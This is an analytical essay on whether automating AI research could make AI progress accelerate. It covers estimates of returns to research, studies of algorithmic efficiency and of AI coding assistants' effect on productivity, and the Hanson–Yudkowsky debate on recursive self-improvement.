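Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argued in a 2025 guest post for Epoch AI that a key question is whether important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have the most detailed evidence. They set out to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

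The researchers began with a small Transformer and swapped its components for older versions one at a time, measuring how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from the Transformer design itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlap. Including other studies' estimates for better data and other methods the researchers hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

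Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

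| Change since the LSTM | Saving at 2023 scale | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Early Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the doublings, and both save more computing power at larger scales. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate, perhaps because of better training data or many small improvements that the study missed. For a training run of 10^16 calculations, about the size of a notable 2013 model on the study's trend, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than a decade of Moore's law would bring.

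Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. Suppose a company only trains a larger version of the same modern Transformer each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with a slightly older Transformer, they wouldn't improve at all. An estimate of r based on the LSTM comparison counts gains from buying chips as returns to research, even though those gains would stop on fixed hardware.

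The gains depended on researchers inventing the Transformer as well as on better chips. Without it, companies would have scaled up LSTMs, which are less efficient. The Transformer and the extra computing power each made the other more valuable, so no way of dividing the credit between them is really correct.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest this may be because growing computing power led researchers to look for algorithms that work at large scale. Those researchers had little reason to look for the best algorithm for a fixed amount of computing power. AI researchers with fixed hardware would have a strong reason to do so, as some academic laboratories already do. If so, the record of past progress reflects what researchers chose to look for more than what they could have found.

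The measurements are also fairly fragile. The largest models in the experiments were tiny by 2023 standards, so small errors in the trends grow large when extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have improved how the LSTMs scaled. They didn't test better training data themselves, and their study ends in 2023, before the rise of models trained to reason at length.

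Gundlach and colleagues' results also bear on Eth and Davidson's hope of replacing large experiments with small ones. They warn that a method with huge benefits at scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make a small model worse. Limits on computing power would then make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful. But they detected the Transformer's growing advantage using models of under 30 million parameters, by comparing several sizes instead of relying on one. Knowing what to look for made this much easier, but the result suggests that careful small experiments can reveal at least some methods that are useful at scale.

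### How much of r could be hardware growth?

A rough calculation for frontier companies starts with the estimate of 1.07, which is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by staff growth of 0.86. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.19. If experimental compute grew equally fast and σ is 1, research effort grew at a weighted average of 0.86 and 1.19.

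The middle column below divides efficiency growth by that average. The last column multiplies the result by labour's weight, which gives the number that must exceed 1 if hardware is fixed and the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall.

| Weight of computing power in research effort | r after counting computing power | Effective r on fixed hardware if experiments don't get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
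| 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2/3 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The right weight is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models, which would support using the bottom row.

Counting computing power lowers r by only about 10–20%, because computing power didn't grow much faster than staff. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration has efficiency, staff and experimental compute all tripling each year, so it gives a return of 1 whatever the weights. The much bigger drop in the last column occurs because one input stays fixed after automation while the other grows. If the compute needed per experiment falls in step with gains in algorithmic efficiency, the middle column applies instead. With equal weights, halving r, as Eth and Davidson do, gives a value between the two columns, closer to the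 lower one.

Hardware could explain more of the older estimates, because the number of authors grew slowly. In computer vision, efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and authors at 0.64, which gives a measured r of about 1.45. If experimental compute grew as fast as the training budgets of notable models, at a continuous rate of 1.41 a year, weighting authors and compute equally would lower r to 0.90. Hardware growth would then account for more than a third of the measured value. Ordinary vision experiments probably grew more slowly than the largest training runs, so the true share may well be smaller.

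Gundlach and colleagues' figures allow a stricter test for language models. The 20-fold gain for small training runs is about 4.3 doublings, or 37% of the 11.7 doublings at the growing frontier. Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r, 1.89, by that fraction gives 0.70. This probably lowers r too much, because researchers limited to 2013 hardware would have looked for algorithms that suited it.

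These figures treat a doubling of efficiency as one doubling of AI labour. Forethought estimates that it is equivalent to two doublings, which would double the bottom three values in the last column, to between 0.57 and 1.26. Progress could then accelerate on fixed hardware even if experiments never needed less computing power, but only if computing power has a fairly small weight in research.

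## How much did AI assistants speed up AI researchers?

Computing power grew throughout the years covered by the published estimates of r. AI assistants came much later, so they could only have affected the most recent data.

### Which assistants did researchers have?

The table sets the main generations of coding assistants beside the estimates of r whose data end in the same years.

| Years | Typical AI assistance | Estimates whose data end then |
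|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | No widely used coding assistant | Algorithms in general (2014), satisfiability solvers and linear programming (2018), reinforcement learning (2019) |
| 2021–2022 | Code completion, which suggests code as a programmer types | Computer vision (2022) |
| 2023–2024 | Chatbots that write short pieces of code | Language models (2023), chess (2024) |
| 2025 | Agents that edit files and run code | Frontier companies (2025) |
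| 2026 | Agents that work for hours and delegate to other agents | None |

GitHub previewed its code-completion tool, Copilot, in 2021 and launched it in June 2022. It was the first widely adopted coding assistant based on a large language model, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The vision data end in 2022, so Forethought's estimate of 1.2, which starts from those data, can't include much help from assistants either.

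The early tools seem to have changed little, even at a frontier company. Anthropic describes its work in 2021–2023 as people writing code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. For the next two years, staff copied snippets from chatbots into their text editors. The amount of code each engineer added to the company's codebase stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only in 2025, when Claude could run code itself. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and engineers may have used early assistants to write better code instead of more. But if chatbots had made coding several times faster, each engineer would probably have added more code.

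### Trials with and without AI

The best-known experiment comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew well. Each developer listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them about a fifth faster, which overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points.

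This is decent evidence that early-2025 tools didn't help experts much on code they knew well, but weaker evidence about AI researchers, who often write short new programs to test an idea. Demirer and colleagues cite a review of studies, mainly of early tools, in which most estimates of generative AI's effect on individual tasks fall between 15% and 50%. Those studies cover many kinds of work besides coding.

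METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, which makes them about 1.22 times as fast, and the new developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include the possibility of no effect.

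By then, many developers refused to join the trial because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they were leaving out some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

A trial understates the time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI speeds up. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the total. If the developer keeps three of the five faster tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven tasks take six hours with AI instead of seven hours, and the trial finds a saving of only 14%.

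Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded in February 2026 that AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much more.

### Code written and software shipped

Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem of recruiting volunteers by using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. Matching within the same year would have been risky because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

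The table shows activity after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without adoption. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and a release is a numbered version of a program that users can install.

| Tools adopted | Lines of code | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Code completion and both kinds of agent | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Developers with all the tools wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues think the bottleneck is the remaining human work, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, which makes the two strong complements. With that elasticity and equal weights, the formula that Whitfill and Wu use for labour and computing power implies that even unlimited code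 would raise the next stage's output by at most 26%.

Developers weren't randomly assigned to use agents, and they may adopt one just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look better than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. We can also compare their result for code completion with an earlier field experiment on the same tool. The small rise in releases is harder to interpret, because a release may contain more features or fewer bugs than it would have without AI. But the app store data don't suggest a large increase in useful software that the release count missed. The number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them.

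AI researchers often write code that runs once, produces a graph and gets deleted without ever being released, so the bottlenecks in commercial software may matter less to them. They have other bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next. We shouldn't apply the 30% figure directly to AI research, but it is a good reason not to measure progress by the amount of code.

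### What researchers say about themselves

Survey respondents report much larger gains than trials have measured. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on how METR phrased the question.

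The two answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken far too long. The time saved is large, but the project barely needed a dashboard. Anthropic gives an example of more useful work from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, nobody would have spent four years on it, so the company's gain is the value of fewer errors, not four years of an engineer's salary.

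Even the estimates of value are probably too high. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in METR's trial were taking longer to finish tasks with AI. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the developers in the trial also thought AI was making them faster. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see published work from two of them, and judged that both were overstating their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

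Figures from inside a frontier company are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

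Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole was lower than its figures for code and researcher output. In August 2026 the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Within the same few months, it also reported 8 times as much code, and 4 times as much output by its researchers' own estimate.

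### From faster coding to faster AI progress

Some of that drop may come from overconfident survey answers, but a large drop would be normal even if everybody answered accurately, because speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before (Amdahl's law).

Suppose coding takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 70 hours of other work and 7.5 hours of coding, or 77.5 in total. The researcher can therefore finish 29% more projects in the same time (100/77.5 = 1.29). If coding became instantaneous, the increase would be only 43%, because the other 70 hours would remain.

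Converting the 29% into AI progress takes several more steps. The table shows these steps with illustrative values from earlier calculations.

| What speeds up | Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | AI makes it four times as fast | 300% |
| Each researcher's output | Coding takes 30% of research time | 29% |
| Total research effort | Labour has half the weight, and computing power stays fixed | 14% |
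| Software progress | λ = 0.6, so extra effort partly duplicates other work | 8% |
| Overall AI progress | Software contributes 44% of progress and hardware the rest | 3% |

The third row uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, so effort rises with the square root of labour. If researchers can't do much without more experiments, the gain is smaller. The duplication penalty in the fourth row may not apply to better tools, and without it software progress would still speed up by 14%. The last row is based on efficiency tripling each year and the computing power for training growing 4.1-fold. This row doesn't affect r, which concerns only software, but it explains why a large change in researchers' daily work might be hard to see in the performance of new models.

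Even the 8% wouldn't last if the assistant stopped improving, because the greater difficulty of finding new ideas would eventually offset it.

The example assumes that researchers don't change how they work. The gain could exceed 29% if they do, for example by quickly writing ten variants to test an idea instead of thinking carefully about which one to write. AI can also help outside coding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. If AI also doubled the speed of half the non-coding work in the example, a project would take 60 hours and output would rise by 67%.

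Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which would mean finishing the 100-hour project in 25 hours. If coding takes only 30% of the time, faster coding alone can't achieve this, because the other work would still take 70 hours. Either Anthropic's researchers spend much more of their time on coding, or AI was already saving them a lot of time on other work by March 2026, or the staff overestimated the speedup.

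Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to check whether AI help was strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, short of the 15% threshold, which would require a more than ninefold gain.

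That calculation is biased upward in one way, because it uses a survey answer that is probably too high and treats researchers' output as the whole of research effort. But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest models. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. A twofold gain over those 8 points would be 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, so even an accurate average for 2025–2026 would soon be out of date.

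### AI's share of research work in 2026

Some companies now measure how much of their research is done by AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that frontier companies publish such figures regularly. Anthropic's index grades tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

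*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

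Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness, but the same bias would affect the February figure, so it probably can't explain such a large rise. Converting the share into a speed-up is harder. If Claude's 26% of the work used to take 26% of staff time and now took none, output would rise by 35%. The true figure would be lower because supervision takes some time, but higher because Claude also helps with most of the other 74%.

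Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 in which people outside the company used its coding agent. In a typical session, the person made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. The users were not only AI researchers, but this split fits the example above, where faster execution does not reduce thinking time.

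Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck of this kind, with human review slowing work down as Claude wrote more code. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. Anthropic calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding assistants rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, doubling about every four weeks. This also suggests the change is very recent. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been below 1% at the start of 2026. If it had reached 10% by July, it was 0.1% in January.

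Assistants may still have been important in 2025. A cheap tool can save a lot of expensive labour, and a company may take time to learn how much to use it. Agents that run for hours use far more computing power per task than code completion, so the amount of useful work probably grew less than 100-fold.

### Which estimates could include help from AI assistants?

Estimates whose data end before 2021 could not include a speedup from AI assistants. For vision and language models, the effect is small even with a deliberately high guess of the speedup. If assistants made all researchers 50% faster at coding by the end of the data, and coding took 30% of their time, each researcher's output would be 11% higher. Spread over a decade or so, this adds about 0.01 a year to the growth of effort. It lowers the vision estimate from 1.44 to 1.42 and the language-model estimate from 1.89 to 1.86, changes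 that are tiny compared with the uncertainty in either. The chess data end a year later, but the count of tests already includes some of the assistants' help.

Frontier companies differ because coding agents were in use during the last year of data behind Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07. The table adds three possible gains to staff growth of 0.86 a year, spreading each gain over three years.

| Output per researcher by late 2025, compared with no AI | Basis | r after counting AI help |
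|---|---|---|
| 1.06 times | Coding is 1.22 times as fast, as for METR's returning developers, and takes 30% of the time | 1.05 |
| 1.3 times | What survey respondents recalled for March 2025 | 0.97 |
| 2 times | What survey respondents reported for March 2026 | 0.84 |

A gain of about 20% would bring the estimate down to 1, and the true gain by late 2025 could easily have been above or below that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's more recent acceleration to AI help but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. This counts against the bottom row. The table also overcorrects somewhat, because half the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency figure comes from data that end in 2022 or 2023.

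Ho and Whitfill's rough estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 has the same problem to a lesser degree. It counts computing power as well as staff, so measured effort grew faster and the same AI help changes the estimate less.

Estimates that use data from 2026 will need a much larger correction. If the survey is accurate, the speedup from AI assistants rose from 1.3 to 2 times between March 2025 and March 2026, which added 0.43 to the growth of research effort that year. A study of that year that counted only staff, growing at 0.86, would overstate r by half. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the cost of agents relative to human labour, how researchers divide their time and how many experiments they run. A study could use such records to count AI labour directly instead of relying on researchers' memories.

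## Have machines been improving machines all along?

AI coding assistants are new, but engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Some writers conclude that self-improvement is an old process, and that automating AI research would merely continue it. If they are right, forecasters shouldn't expect a sharp break from past growth when AI takes over the research.

### The case for continuity

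I. J. Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine far more intelligent than any human. The programmer Tim Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that the process needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and that we already have one in "the man-machine symbiosis". Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Programs also do much of the work of programming. When Tyler began, programmers wrote machine code and spent much of their time fitting it into 32 kilobytes of memory. High-level languages later took over most of that work, and refactoring tools began to reorganise code without changing what it does.

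Tyler expects people to drop out of this process gradually. Machines will write most of the code while people still supervise them, and people will then review it less and less. Removing the last slow human shouldn't cause a sudden jump, because progress will already be fast by then. This forecast has held up fairly well so far, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code while people still direct the work.

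*The Singularity is Nonsense*, also by Tyler, adds that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so steady exponential growth has no special moment at which an explosion could begin. This assumes that growth stays exponential, but if r is above 1, growth after full automation would be faster than exponential.

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a similar argument about Intel that Ramez Naam, a software engineer and novelist, made in 2010. Intel's engineers design chips on computers, so faster chips allow more detailed simulations and let design software do more of the engineers' work. This helps Intel make the next chips faster still. Naam counts such a company as a superhuman intelligence, because no individual could do what its people and computers do together. Yet the growth of Intel and Google slowed as they got larger, which Naam attributes to negative feedback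 loops. In a debate with George Dvorsky, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam says one reason for slow progress is that many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each linear gain.

Company growth, however, is a poor measure of this feedback. A search company's revenue growth will slow once most people use its search engine, even if its engineers are improving the technology faster than ever. The better evidence for Naam's view is that chips improved at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, even though each generation helped engineers design the next.

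The philosopher Magnus Vinding extends the argument to the whole economy. Even Intel contributes only a small part of what it needs to make a chip. Vinding expects that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, hardware production and energy would become the new bottlenecks. An intelligence explosion would then depend on explosive economic growth. Growth has accelerated sharply before, but Vinding is sceptical that it will again, given recent trends. This objection applies to a software intelligence explosion only if a fixed stock of computing power would hold back research.

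Eric Drexler, an AI researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the most detailed account of AI research itself. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate", with automation already under way. This leads to something like recursive improvement, but without a single agent trying to make itself more intelligent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops this alternative to the usual picture of superintelligence as one rational agent.

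A later Drexler essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, describes how the automation works. Automatic differentiation let many more researchers work with neural networks. Better methods for choosing a model's settings are often at least ten times more efficient than trying every combination. Each tool makes some part of research easier, and researchers then attempt more ambitious projects. Drexler calls this "a gradual accumulation of capabilities, not sudden systemic leaps".

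Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, expects even slower growth. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that models will become central to their own development, but predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential because more work gets lost or repeated as a developer uses more agents and computing power.

### What a steady record can prove

Most of these arguments rest on the same inference. Machines have helped improve machines for decades while progress stayed fairly steady, so the next stage of automation will probably bring steady progress too.

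A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, responds well to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It shows mathematically why one might not. If a self-improving machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, then after time T its intelligence is only about T log T. Between T = 100 and T = 200, intelligence rises 2.3-fold, hardly more than the doubling that linear growth would bring.

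The economist Robin Hanson made a related point in late 2008, when he debated self-improving AI in a series of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean either that growth accelerates or just that several things help each other to grow. Things can help each other to grow without growth ever accelerating.

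The continuity view's prediction of steady progress under full automation depends on three claims: that a feedback loop from machines to better machines existed, that it was strong enough to drive much of past progress, and that its strength will stay about the same when AI does the research.

### The compiler that compiles itself

There's little doubt that such loops exist, and an optimising compiler is a particularly simple one. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang explains it in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). A programmer has a slow compiler, CompilerZero, which also produces slow programs. The programmer writes source code for a better compiler and uses CompilerZero to turn it into a working program, CompilerOne. This produces fast programs but is itself slow, because CompilerZero made it. The programmer then feeds CompilerOne its own source code, which produces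 CompilerTwo. The times in this table are invented:

| Compiler | Source code | Which compiler made it | Time it takes to compile a large program | Programs it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompilerZero | Old | An earlier one | 60 minutes | Slow |
| CompilerOne | New | CompilerZero | 60 minutes | Fast |
| CompilerTwo | New | CompilerOne | 30 minutes | Fast |
| Next attempt | New | CompilerTwo | 30 minutes | Fast |

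CompilerTwo is the product of a program improving itself. But when it compiles the same source code again, the result is an exact copy of CompilerTwo, because the source code determines which instructions a compiler produces. CompilerTwo does the same work as CompilerOne in half the time, but that speed affects only how soon it produces the instructions, so the improvement stops after one pass.

Yudkowsky considered an exception during the debate with Hanson. Some compilers could search for optimisations until they run out of time, so a faster compiler would find more. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster. It can then do 20% more optimising in the same time, which raises the total gain to 24%. The next pass brings it to 24.8%. Even if the loop repeats forever, the total never exceeds 25%, because each pass adds only a fifth as much as the one before. If each pass added as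 much as the last, the total would grow without limit.

Chiang treats the compiler as a useful precedent for AI. Compilers have compiled their own source code since the 1960s and have improved enormously, but people made all the improvements. Chiang also doubts that a program can get much better at everything at once. A compiler for Halide, a language just for image processing, can match or beat code that an expert tunes by hand, but it can't compile itself because nobody could write a compiler in Halide. General-purpose compilers can compile themselves, but they have trouble matching expert programmers.

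Yudkowsky uses the same example to argue that compilers are little evidence about AI. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares the compiler to someone with a $100,000 salary who buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. Their income rises once, to $100,500, and then stays there. An investor who puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest gets 4% annual growth, which doubles the money about every 18 years. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that keeps getting better at improving itself would be like the reinvested interest.

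Neither conclusion follows from the compiler alone. A person did the important step of writing better source code. Under full automation, AI would do that step too, and Chiang's example leaves out this change. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has already gone further than a compiler can, by slightly speeding up the training of the Gemini models it depends on. The comparison with bonds explains how gains could compound, but not how fast they would compound in AI research.

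Chiang's stronger argument doesn't depend on compilers. An AI as capable as an average programmer, running at 100 times human speed, could do a century of work in a year. At a thousand lines of code for each day of that century, it could write almost all of Windows XP, but it might never have the new idea that a smarter AI requires. Major ideas usually come from many people building on each other's work. After James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, they stayed active for decades, but other people made the later breakthroughs. This is a good reason to doubt that one isolated program would rapidly improve itself. It is a weaker objection to automating a whole field, where many AIs could read and build on each other's results.

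### How strong was the old loop?

Hanson's best historical case is a team that tried to create a strong feedback loop. In posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson first imagines a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them further, and keeps going until it can dominate most industries. He says the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to this plan.

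Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build rapidly improving tools for thinking. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He had foreseen many of the tools that office workers use today, years before almost anyone else. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argues that this is because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

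Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's loop was weak, but for a reason he thought wouldn't apply to AI. A better mouse gives an engineer like Engelbart a small advantage, but most of the work of inventing the next tool stays just as hard, because faster computers don't make the engineer think faster.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes testing a feedback loop's strength by changing the tools and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. Suppose Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they couldn't learn how the machines worked. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time for computing power would change from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. At an 18-month doubling time, computers improve about a hundredfold in ten years. If that improvement shortens the doubling time by a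 month, the elasticity of progress with respect to computing power is only about 0.01.

A commenter named Jed, who had worked at Intel for years, thought this was wrong. Engineers rely on physical simulations to find the slowest paths through a chip, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster. That is an elasticity of around 1 for design alone. But shrinking transistors requires a lot of physical experimentation, which faster computers would speed up much less.

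Jed was recalling work from years earlier and answering a hypothetical question, so we shouldn't put much weight on the number. But Jed also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, which helps the continuity view. Feedback from better computers may therefore have contributed a great deal to chip design without speeding up the whole process, because the designs were also becoming harder.

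The steady record of past progress puts an upper limit on how strong the feedback from better tools was. If better tools had been enough to sustain acceleration without more researchers, progress would have sped up long ago. We can infer much less about how far below that limit the feedback was. We would see steady growth if tools contributed a lot, but also if they contributed little and a growing workforce produced most of the progress.

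### Would its strength stay the same?

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) explains how a feedback process can look stable and then change abruptly. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor. As they pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, the neutron level rose and then levelled off after each pull. After one more pull, k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, reached 1.0006. The neutron level then kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Someone extrapolating from the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again.

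Yudkowsky's uranium example shows only that years of steady behaviour with k below 1 are not enough to predict what happens when k rises above 1. He doesn't claim that AI research resembles uranium. A forecaster also needs to know what determines k and whether automation would change it.

Economists have a similar warning, the Lucas critique. The Phillips curve described how unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, but people had observed it while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped doing so in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect more inflation, and the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky thinks Moore's law is similar. It describes how quickly human engineers, with brains of constant speed, solved the problems of making better chips, so faster engineers should solve them sooner.

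*Sustained Strong Recursion* takes this to its limit by imagining that Intel's engineers are themselves software running on the latest chips. The engineers still need 18 months of their own working time for each doubling of computing speed. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months by an ordinary clock, the third 4.5, and the whole infinite series finishes in 36 months. If y is the engineers' working time and t is ordinary time, measured in suitable units, then:

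dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a constant, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C. Yudkowsky says this would not really happen. The calculation assumes, among other things, that factories and laboratory equipment also speed up. He uses it to contrast engineers who use computers with engineers who run on them. Chips from six doublings in the future would make the simulated engineers progress 64 times as fast, while Yudkowsky guesses that human engineers who only use such chips would progress a few percent faster.

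But the argument also depends on improvements not getting harder to find too quickly. Yudkowsky argues that if difficulty followed any regular curve steep enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made less than exponential progress, which is not what happened. He overlooks that a growing workforce can keep progress exponential even when r is below 1.

Yudkowsky's conclusion probably holds for chips despite this objection. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* notes that Intel's investment in research grew exponentially but more slowly than computing power, so r was above 1. Estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to above 1, so the same reasoning can't show whether faster researchers would produce acceleration there.

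Values of r near 1 also make Yudkowsky's predictions look too extreme, because progress could appear steady for a long time. According to a later summary of the post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected a process that can improve other processes to either stall or explode when applied to itself, with human-scale progress extremely unlikely. Growth would stay steady forever only if r were exactly 1. But if each doubling of efficiency took 97% as long as the last, efficiency would have to rise more than a millionfold before it doubled twice as fast.

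The long historical record is not steady either. Hanson sees perhaps four occasions when growth jumped to a much faster rate, starting with the evolution of animal brains and followed by humans, farming and industry. Extrapolating from these, Hanson suggested that another jump might come within a century, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether a single AI or a small team could race ahead of everyone else. Four jumps are too few for a precise forecast, but they give Hanson a reason to expect another, while someone who starts with the industrial era sees steady growth.

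### People and tools as one system

Yudkowsky's case rests heavily on the fact that human brains stayed the same while technology improved. Tyler replies that brains were only part of the system. The people who built mud huts and spaceships had much the same brains, and Tyler attributes the difference in what they built to education and machines. Tyler also thinks the test of taking away Intel engineers' computers is too narrow, because it would leave most of the help from Intel's chips in place. The chips also help other companies write software, build monitors and put information online, and Intel's engineers use all of these.

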